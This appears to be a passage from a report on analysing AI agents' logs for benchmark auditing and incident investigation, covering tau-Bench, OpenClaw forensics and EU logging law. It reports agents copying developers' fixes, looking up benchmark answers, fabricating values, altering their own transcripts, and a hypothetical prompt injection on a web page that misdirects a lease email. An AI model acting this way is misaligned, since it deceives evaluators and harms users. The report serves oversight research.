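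SWE-bench Verified gives an agent an old version of a real software project and a bug report, then uses automatic tests to check whether the agent has fixed the bug. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's change history, found the developers' own later fix, and copied it, including the comments. A copied fix can pass the tests as easily as an original one, but the copying is visible in the transcript, which contains the command that opened the developers' fix.

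### Conduct that the scores had hidden

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They also used Docent, Transluce's tool for searching transcripts, to have GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

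One of the four, AssistantBench, has questions that require an agent to visit several websites. In eight cases, an agent came across the answer in the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper online. At least two of these agents carried on without using the answer, so not all eight cases were cheating. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce published research by running its code, some agents searched the code for a chart's axis label instead of producing the chart. Another agent could not get a script to work, so it typed in made-up values.

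In the transcripts, Kapoor and colleagues also found a mistake in the official agent for τ-Bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent comes with example conversations to guide the model, and some of them were taken from the test. The team had already spent $1,000 on runs with this agent and discarded the results. In other transcripts, agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark scores that failure as zero, the same as a refusal to book, although the wrong charge is worse for the customer.

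These findings are better evidence that the conduct occurs than of how often it occurs. People checked at least 30 flagged runs for each of three kinds of conduct and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. Cheating was not among the three, and the team did not measure how many cases GPT-5 had missed.

Other researchers have since taken up the practice. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing logs. Mohl and colleagues describe an automated audit of 168 benchmarks that found more major faults when it included transcripts. Some researchers audit their own runs before publishing. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which tests agents on writing solver programs, used an AI model and a keyword search to look for forbidden internet access. People then reviewed every flagged run and spot-checked several others. The paper's results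 exclude runs with confirmed cheating.

### What to keep, and what the τ-Bench logs revealed

Several of the leaderboard's researchers later argued that logs should routinely be read this way. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), anyone who relies on a benchmark score to deploy an agent makes three assumptions, none of which a pass-or-fail result can test: that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability carries over to real use, and that the agent does nothing dangerous along the way.

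They divide the record that researchers should keep into three parts:

- The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including the task, its tools, the settings of the runtime and any system prompt. They can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the runtime and the model's provider may each add instructions.
- The execution is the loop itself, with the model's reasoning, tool calls, results and errors at each step.
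- The outputs are the final answer, the reason the run stopped, and what the grader received, which rules it applied and what it decided. Graders make mistakes too. A scoring fault in a benchmark called HCAST led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

An investigator may need only the record of an agent's actions to show that it can do something, but also needs the full instructions to judge that it cheated. Reading the change history, for example, is cheating only if the task rules it out.

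Their procedure has four steps. Researchers first choose which of the three assumptions to test, then check that the logs contain the information the test needs. Next they write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a transcript shows the conduct, and compare an AI model's labels with human ones. Finally they compare the labels with the scores. If agents cheat mainly in runs that they fail anyway, the cheating has hardly inflated the results, though it may still matter for safety.

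Kirgis and colleagues applied the procedure to the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. For a task with n attempts and c successes, it is the number of ways to choose five successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any five:

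pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

An agent that succeeds in eight attempts out of ten scores 56/252, or 22%, on that task. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The team first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. It then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Finally, the team checked every task by hand and judged 25 of the 50 flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

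Kirgis and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability. Agents averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that were kept, so they must have averaged about 1.6% on the 25 that were discarded (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Broken tasks would produce a score that low, but so would very hard ones. The search started from tasks that agents failed, and the rubric applied only to failed runs, so it could not find a flaw that let a wrong answer pass. The 40.0% also covers only the tasks that were kept, and agents might do better or worse on repaired versions of the others.

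The list of flawed tasks is better supported. After finishing, the team discovered that Amazon researchers had already checked the same benchmark by hand. The table compares the Amazon list and the two AI models' lists with the team's 25 tasks. Precision is the share of tasks on a list that the team also judged flawed, and recall is the share of the team's 25 tasks that the list includes.

| List | Tasks flagged | Also among the team's 25 | Precision | Recall |
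|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

The two human lists agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The other nine show that careful people can disagree about what counts as a flaw, so the AI models' scores depend on which list is used as the standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list, so its recall would be 100% if that list were the standard.

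A second analysis covered 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them by score alone would have missed this difference. But Kirgis and colleagues report no precision or recall for the AI model that labelled these conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

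Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that AI models are too unreliable to judge other models. In an earlier test that *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites, the best model correctly judged the safety of only 74.42% of 569 records of agents' conduct. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but the reliability of any particular model at reading transcripts still has to be measured.

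### From a suspicion to a rate

Mohl and colleagues made that measurement. They built automated readers by giving AI models written instructions for finding four kinds of flaw, including access to information that lets an agent pass without doing the intended work. Human reviewers scored transcripts from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that affects the result), and a score of 2 or more counted as a violation. The team refined the instructions on one set of transcripts, then ran the readers on another set without changing the instructions further.

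For answer access, the second set contained 1,081 transcripts, of which people labelled 333. A random sample would have included few violations, so the team aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. GPT-5.4 had flagged 52 of the 62 violations in the sample, or 84%. But unflagged transcripts were much more common in the full set, so each of the ten misses represented more transcripts than each hit. Correcting for this lowered estimated recall to 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 84%. GPT-5.4 also flagged 16% of the clean transcripts.

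These error rates make the raw number of flags misleading. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation. The reader flags 91 of them (70%) and 139 of the 870 clean ones (16%). It has then flagged 23% of the transcripts, when the true rate is 13%. A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.23 − 0.16) / (0.70 − 0.16) ≈ 0.13

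The corrected estimate needs its own margin of error, because it falls from 16% to 10% as the false-alarm rate rises from 14% to 18%, the limits of that rate's confidence interval. That range doesn't include uncertainty in the recall. The correction also fails on transcripts unlike those in the test. The readers flagged nearly every run of CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, probably because its tasks require agents to find information they are not supposed to have.

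Reviewers who find no violations also need to calculate how likely that result would be if violations were present. If 5% of runs contain a violation and a human reviewer notices 80% of those, each transcript has a 4% chance of producing a finding. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is 0.96ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 75 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues recommend that number for human reviewers, and about 120 for an automated reader that catches half the violations.

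Mohl and colleagues let human reviewers see the automated reader's output while labelling the second set, which could have biased their labels towards it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers see neither the automated reader's output nor the result the researchers expect.

The wording of a definition can also change the measured rate of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures cheating on coding tests, instructs one of its readers to answer "cheating" whenever it is unsure. This is sensible if a person will check each flag, but otherwise it inflates the rate.

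### Definitions written after reading the logs

A researcher who reads 50 transcripts with an open mind will probably notice something odd in a few of them. If the researcher then writes a definition to fit those few and counts matching cases in the same 50, the count cannot be zero. The definition may depend on accidental details of those runs, and the researcher may have tried several others that gave less interesting results. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat such exploration as a necessary early step, but not as rigorous evidence. It is necessary because some conduct is hard to predict; few people would have written a definition of looking up the benchmark before seeing an agent do it.

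In their own example, models did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Some transcripts showed models refusing the task, but a search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals. The team defined four categories and had an AI model label the transcripts with them. On whether a model had refused, the AI's labels matched a researcher's almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 out of 1. The team noticed only afterwards that some models were giving up and calling the task unsolvable, and it widened the definition of refusal to include these cases. The high score had shown that the AI applied the original definition consistently, but not that the definition was right. The wider definition is also debatable, because in a test like ExploitGym it could count an honest report that a task is impossible as a refusal.

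After the change, the team checked the reader against the same validation set. New transcripts would have made a stricter test, since the old ones had prompted the change. In Mohl and colleagues' figures, results on the transcripts used for development were a poor guide to results on unseen ones. Their Claude Sonnet 4.6 reader caught 98% of the tasks that were open to guessing in the development transcripts, but only 44% in the unseen set. Part of the fall may be due to chance, since the first figure rests on only ten confirmed cases, or to the different benchmarks in the unseen set. GPT-5.4's recall for answer access rose from 53% to 70%.

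Unseen runs should also come from different tasks, as they did in this study, because repeated attempts at one task tend to share the same quirks. The τ-Bench analysis didn't do this, since the team refined its rubric on the same 50 tasks that it reported. The manual checks and Amazon's list largely compensate for this in the findings about flawed tasks. But the precision of 66% to 73% may overstate the AI models' accuracy, and repeating the analysis on the benchmark's separate set of retail tasks would show whether precision is similar there.

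### Easy to reuse, harder to publish

Benchmark logs are the easiest records to reuse in this way. The customers and bookings in τ-Bench are invented, so its transcripts contain little personal data. Benchmark tasks are known and usually have an answer key, whereas Anthropic had none for the millions of transcripts it searched for break-ins. Checking how an agent got its score is also close to the logs' original purpose. If researchers publish the logs, anyone who disputes a definition can apply a different one to the same runs. However, agents that browse the live web can collect real people's details, which Dubois and colleagues advise removing when preparing the logs for analysis.

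The main drawback of publishing logs is that it can spoil the test. The transcript of a successful run contains the task and a working answer, which a later model may learn in training or a later agent may find online. Kapoor and colleagues published their logs on Hugging Face, where some of their agents had found the AssistantBench answers.

Leaks of this kind are hard to detect afterwards. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without having looked for it, apparently remembering it from training. The transcript shows no source for the key, and neither the automated readers nor the human reviewer could decide whether using it broke the rules.

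Developers may also object that logs expose trade secrets or private data, and transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks. Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. Controlled access protects the benchmark's answers but lets fewer people check the findings, and redaction may remove instructions or reasoning that an evaluator needs to recognise cheating. Benchmark developers could avoid part of this problem by retiring some tasks each year and publishing full logs only for those tasks.

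## OpenClaw: what an agent leaves on its user's computer

Unlike benchmark researchers, who can decide before a test what to log, someone who installs an agent at home gets whatever records its programmers chose to save. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their computer or a rented server and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser, send email and manage a calendar, and its developers intend it to run day and night. The language model behind it often runs on the servers of a company such as Google or Anthropic, but OpenClaw stores most of its records on the user's disk.

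In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report what they believe is the first forensic study of such an assistant. They read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data, then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire disk they could copy at any time. They copied the disk, performed one action, such as sending a voice message or adding a calendar event, and copied the disk again. A script compared the two copies and listed every file that had been added, deleted or renamed, or whose contents or timestamps had changed. They filtered out the operating system's background changes, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

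The method is good at showing where evidence is, because the researchers knew exactly what they had done between two copies. They did not test how long the evidence lasts, so the method shows much less about that. They used only one operating system, Debian Linux, and left out main memory, network traffic and OpenClaw's companion phone apps. OpenClaw was changing quickly during the study, so later versions may store things differently.

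### What the files contain

Nearly everything is in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Subject | Where OpenClaw stores it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model, permissions and messaging channels | openclaw.json and its backups | Backups give only approximate dates for older settings |
| Persona and standing instructions | Text files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | The text may have changed since the incident |
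| Memory | MEMORY.md, USER.md, daily notes and a search database | The text may have changed since the incident |
| Conversations and tool use | A transcript for each session | Reasoning appears only as far as the model's provider released it |
| Scheduled tasks | A list of jobs and a log of each job's runs | Some runs appear in the main transcript, others in separate ones |
| Tasks given to subagents | A register of runs, plus the subagents' transcripts | By default, OpenClaw clears register entries within about an hour |
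| Events while the program runs | Daily logs in a temporary folder outside the main one | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |

The transcripts are the most detailed source. For each tool call, OpenClaw saves the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. It saves the result with the same identifier, the output, an error flag and a timestamp. An investigator can therefore match each result to its call and see when it was recorded. The METR and Redwood team could only estimate times from OpenAI's transcripts. Deleting a session leaves its transcript on the disk. OpenClaw adds the word "deleted" and a time to the file's name and removes the file from the index.

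The transcripts also contain most of what an investigator needs to know about conversations. A Telegram message comes with the sender's name, account number and the minute it was sent, so an investigator may be able to tell the owner's request from someone else's. But with some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user, not the reasoning or tool calls, so an entry in the transcript does not prove that the user knew about it.

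A subagent's transcript can mislead because it records a task from the main agent as a message from the user. Someone reading only that file could blame the owner for an instruction that the main agent wrote. The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent, and the two files share an identifier. For scheduled work, the job logs help identify actions that did not immediately follow a request.

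Memory is harder to reconstruct because the files keep changing. If the agent read or edited a memory file with its own tools, the transcript contains the text it read or changed, which an investigator can use to work back to an earlier version. The transcript does not record edits the user made in a text editor.

### What OpenClaw does not keep

At each step, OpenClaw assembles the model's full input from standing instructions, memory, settings and messages, but does not store it. One of its files sometimes lists which memory files were included, but the list may describe only the latest state. That file does not contain the tool descriptions as the model received them.

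The saved reasoning is also incomplete, because OpenClaw saves only what the model's provider sends, and providers such as Anthropic and Google send summaries and encrypted data in place of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. However, a summary has all the weaknesses of the original chain of thought and also leaves out some of its content.

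The temporary logs could fill some of the gaps. They list the tools available to the model around the start of a run, and they record when each tool call started and ended. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may be a sign that someone altered the transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did with theirs. Gruber and Hilgert's free tool makes this comparison automatically. But the logs soon disappear, and OpenClaw deletes old ones when it starts up. An investigator should therefore copy the disk before restarting the agent to see whether it still works.

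A missing file is weak evidence that something didn't happen, because OpenClaw can handle the same request in different ways. When Gruber and Hilgert asked it to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to HEARTBEAT.md, a list of things the agent checks periodically. Someone who looked only at the scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder. OpenClaw did not behave identically each time, even when the researchers held fixed every setting they could control. The folder layout and settings files stayed the same between runs, but the reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes varied. Gruber and Hilgert do not report how often each outcome occurred.

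OpenClaw still keeps more records than some other agent software. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study that recovered no structured record of tool calls from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. That study may have missed some records because it looked for traditional evidence on disks, in memory and on networks, but AutoGen's developers had also dropped its runtime logging.

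### What investigators ask for

Ezell and colleagues based their three kinds of cause on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain leading from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake. For an agent, the chain runs from system factors through contextual factors to cognitive errors. They pair each kind of cause with the records that would help confirm it.

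- System factors come from building the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the runtime's code. The relevant records are system prompts, change logs and logs from each part of the runtime.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job. The task may be ambiguous, a tool may be faulty or have too many permissions, or a web page may be false or malicious. Investigators need the user's messages, the outside text the model received, and details of each tool, including its version and state.
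- Cognitive errors can occur when the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The model's reasoning, responses and actions help to identify them.

The categories overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever one points to a useful fix. Their table of records links users' messages and outside information only to contextual factors, which is too restrictive. An agent that overlooks a warning, for example, makes an error of observation, and investigators need both the text of the warning and the agent's response to establish that.

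OpenClaw's files cover contextual factors and the agent's actions fairly well. They cover system factors much less well, because the training records belong to the model's developer and part of the system prompt may be lost. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these records and supply them on request. They also suggest secure programmes to give investigators access to the model after severe incidents.

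Their framework does not concentrate on attacks, whereas *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. It adds everything the agent read from and wrote to memory, messages between agents, and the chain of delegation, meaning who passed the task to whom and whose permissions each tool call used. A report would also list both the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, and both the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it exercised. If a person approved each action, for example, the agent exercised little autonomy even if it could have acted alone.

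By that standard, OpenClaw's record of tool use is good, but its record of available tools is poor after the first day. Its record of memory is mixed. The transcript shows edits made through the agent's tools, but the model can read MEMORY.md without a tool call because OpenClaw inserts the file directly into the system prompt. Both sets of proposals rest on expert judgement and past incidents, and neither includes a test of whether investigators reach better conclusions with the fuller records.

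### A private file sent to a stranger

A hypothetical case shows which records matter. A user tells OpenClaw over Telegram to check a letting agency's website for a moving date and then email the signed lease to Sam, but the lease goes to a stranger. The agent may have followed a hidden instruction on the website, it may have misread the request and chosen the wrong Sam, or a tool may have failed.

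The investigator can start with the tool call that sent the lease, because its arguments include an address. If the address is correct, the fault is probably in the email tool or the mail service. If it is the stranger's, the investigator then has to find out where it came from. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for this and apply it to 64 saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. They take a value the agent used, such as an account number, check whether it appears in the user's request, and list every earlier outside record that contains it.

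If the stranger's address appears only in the website's text, beside an instruction to send documents there, that is strong evidence of an attack. If it appears in the address book under another Sam, the agent probably misread the request. If the agent looked up the right Sam and the address-book tool returned the wrong entry, the tool was at fault.

| Explanation | Record that decides it | Does OpenClaw keep it? |
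|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The web page's text as the model received it | Yes, in the transcript, if the browser tool returned text |
| Misread request | The user's message and the result of the address search | Yes, along with the original recording of a voice message |
| Faulty address-book tool | The agent's search and the tool's answer | Yes, in the transcript |
| Faulty email tool | The address in the tool call and the mail provider's delivery record | Only the address in the tool call |

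These answers follow from the file formats that Gruber and Hilgert describe. None of the actions they list is an attack, so we can't assume that every browser tool saves the full page.

The search may also find nothing. Yun and colleagues look for exact matches, which would miss an address that a hidden instruction spelled out in words. The model could also have invented the address or taken it from MEMORY.md. If it came from MEMORY.md, the attack may have happened weeks earlier, when another web page led the agent to save a "new address" for Sam. The investigator would then need the transcript of that earlier session. European law requires some logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short to catch an attack planted gradually.

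Finding a hidden instruction does not quite prove that it caused the email. Resampling with the instruction removed could test this, although OpenClaw has only part of the input needed. If the agent misdirected the lease in 60 of 100 reruns with the instruction and in none of 100 without it, the gaps in the input would matter much less.

The agent's own explanation needs checking too. Yun and colleagues asked their agents to cite the inputs behind each action by short labels, such as "in-3", and a separate table linked each label to a record. In 28 cases, an AI model needed the table to establish which record was cited. When the researchers withheld it, Anthropic's Sonnet still named a record in 26 of those cases and was right in 22. A test that counted correct answers would have credited Sonnet with those 22, although the evidence it had did not support them. With the table, Sonnet and the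 other AI model they tested both gave more answers that the evidence supported.

If OpenClaw wrote that it had taken Sam's address "from the second source", an investigator would need a record identifying that source. Even with that record, the investigator would know only what the agent cited, which may not be what influenced it.

### How much access to the model matters

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by how much access the investigator has to the model. Full ("white-box") access includes the weights and training data. Partial ("grey-box") access covers the logs, prompts and tool records of an organisation that uses someone else's model. They place the OpenClaw study in this category. An investigator with no inside access ("black-box") has only the system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour.

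Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the conduct to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm using the assistant has its prompts, documents and tool records, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully, but has low confidence in its own conclusion about the cause because the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these ratings to explain their scheme and did not measure them.

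The ranking works for causes inside the model but is less useful for the lease, because the address the email tool received can be found in the transcript on the user's disk but not in the weights. An investigator should therefore rate confidence separately for each question, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun do for each claim in the firm's final report.

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. The researchers paired the records that AI systems leave with the questions investigators are likely to ask, and judged whether existing forensic methods could answer them. They judged existing methods sufficient to establish what an AI system did, but concluded that linking its actions to a user's input requires new ones. They recommend starting with ordinary documents, test results and version histories, and often leaving the model itself until last. These judgements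 are drawn from the literature, and the researchers applied their list of records to only one real case, a US investigation of a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars.

### The cost of fuller records

Keeping the missing records would be useful but would create other risks. OpenClaw's transcripts can already contain private messages and the contents of any file the agent opened, and saving the full input at every step would copy much of that material repeatedly. The same folder contains passwords and access keys for the user's accounts, so anyone who copies it, whether an investigator or a thief, gets those too. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to cover the access tokens an agent used, but recording an identifier for each token would usually be enough to trace it without letting a reader use it.

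The storage a log needs is easier to measure than its benefit. Yun and colleagues gave an AI model the tool calls and results from 694 runs and asked it to name sources, then repeated the exercise with the agent's short explanations added. The explanations increased the amount of text by 13.9% and changed the answer in 52 runs. Those were among the 87 runs in which the model named a source at least once; in the other 607, it named none either time. The comparison does not show whether the new answers were better, but it suggests that any benefit is concentrated in a small share of runs, which an operator cannot easily identify in advance.

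Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited initial period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation. They would allow longer periods from the start for riskier work, such as giving financial advice or making purchases through someone's accounts. It would be reasonable to treat an assistant with access to its owner's email the same way.

An organisation can keep a complete log without publishing all of it. Pustozerova and colleagues separate preserving evidence from disclosing it, partly because an attacker might cause an incident just to force confidential information into a report. An OpenClaw agent that can run commands on the user's computer may also be able to edit its own transcripts. A second copy on another machine would protect against such edits, but it would also give someone else the user's private messages.

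The model's provider may have such a copy, unless it has agreed with the customer to keep no data. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that strict rules on which customers can have them could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. An OpenClaw user with such an agreement would still have the transcript on their own computer. If the agent or a disk failure destroyed it, the provider's billing records might be all that remained. They could show that the agent had called the model when the lease went out, but not what the model had read or where it had decided to send the file.

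## European law on keeping AI logs and reusing them

In the earlier cases, whether records survived depended mainly on software settings and private contracts. European law adds two sets of rules. The European Union's AI Act will require some systems to keep logs so that people can trace what went wrong. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits what an organisation may do with information about people and how long it may keep it. A log that names a job applicant can fall under both laws.

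The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its logging rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as an employer that buys a tool for ranking job applications.

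These rules would not have applied to most of the earlier cases. OpenClaw is a general assistant with no listed use. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release, and this exemption probably covers the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

### What the logs must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, gives the logs three purposes:

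- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For a recruitment tool, the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but does not specify what the logs must record. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it also lists no fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to memory or delegated tasks.

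Strictly, Article 12 concerns what a system can record, so a provider might sell a tool with detailed logging available but switched off. OpenTelemetry's format, for example, leaves recording of tool-call arguments off by default. The provider's instructions must explain how to collect and store the logs, and the deployer must follow them, so the logs available to an investigator may depend as much on those instructions as on Article 12.

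Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only the logs under each party's own control. If an employer runs the tool on its own servers, the provider may have nothing to keep. Similarly, a model's developer may have no transcript when its customer holds the data.

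### Which duties already apply

The logging rules were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | In force |
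| Incident reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models (AI Act, Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models (Articles 91 and 92) | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Monitoring after sale, incident reports and authorities' access for high-risk systems (Articles 72–74) | 2 August 2026 | In force on paper |
| Logging for listed uses such as recruitment (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | To come |
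| Logging for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | To come |

Articles 72 to 74, in the fourth row, already apply, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the duties on high-risk systems probably bind almost nobody yet. It exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, including every system now on sale, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A regulator could argue otherwise, but a provider would have the stronger case.

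The same exemption will matter for years because it covers a type of system rather than each copy sold. If a provider sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, a private employer could buy another in 2029 and have no duty under the AI Act to keep its logs, provided the design has stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software changes often, so how long a tool stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the language model inside a tool is one.

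### Investigating an incident

Once the duties apply to a provider, Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after sale, including data from deployers. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (such as unlawful discrimination in hiring), or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider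 or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights.

The definition requires harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues observe. They contrast it with California's SB 53, under which a developer may have to report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even before anyone suffers harm. Under the European definition, an agent that broke into a company's server and took nothing might not cause a reportable incident, and the logs that would reveal the break-in could expire without anyone looking at them.

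After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps to preserve the model version that an investigator would need for resampling. However, the provider need not wait for the authorities' consent before altering the system, and the provision does not expressly stop routine deletion of logs.

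The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the draft's aims as early warning, accountability, prompt correction and public trust. The draft (European Commission, 2025) excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Their providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. A separate code of practice gives details, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider it the EU's most practical instrument on incident reporting. According to the code, companies cannot gather all the necessary information after the event.

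### What authorities can demand

Article 21 lets an authority with a good reason require a provider to hand over the logs the provider controls. Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient.

The EU's Omnibus puts one group of systems under the AI Office alone. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, with exceptions for uses such as policing. For this group, the Office can demand explanations, inspect business premises in the EU, and order a company to retain data. The Omnibus lists the retention order as an addition to the ordinary powers of national authorities. Such an order could save logs that would otherwise be deleted during an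 inquiry, but only after the Office learns there is something to investigate.

Articles 91 and 92 concern general-purpose models themselves. The Commission can request documents and other information. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to assess compliance if that information is not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other suitable technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

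API access would be enough for some resampling, but not for reading activations. Article 92's "other suitable means" might include the weights, but the article doesn't mention weights or activations, and a provider would probably contest a request for them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect an outside regulator to have only black-box access and to need the provider's cooperation for anything deeper. They also find no standard way for providers to disclose evidence. This is a fair account of practice, but the AI Office has legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked at OpenAI, where they needed an invitation. Its right of inspection covers only premises in the EU, though.

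### What data protection law protects

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified, either from that information alone or by combining it with other information someone could reasonably obtain. A recruitment tool's log contains personal data about the applicants, the referees they name, and the recruiter whose account number appears beside each decision. The GDPR protects these people, but it gives the AI system no rights and does not shield the system's conduct from scrutiny. If nobody in a log is identifiable, the GDPR does not limit the log's reuse.

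Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for logs. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and bars it from reusing the data in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what those purposes require. Storage limitation bars the organisation from keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to.

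In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidance on purpose limitation under the previous law. They warned that a phrase such as "IT-security purposes" is usually too vague to count as a specified purpose. Companies often describe the purpose of their logs in similar terms.

A new purpose can be compatible without being the same as the old one. Unless the people concerned have consented or a suitable law provides for the reuse, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider at least five factors:

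1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it includes specially protected categories such as ethnic origin or health;
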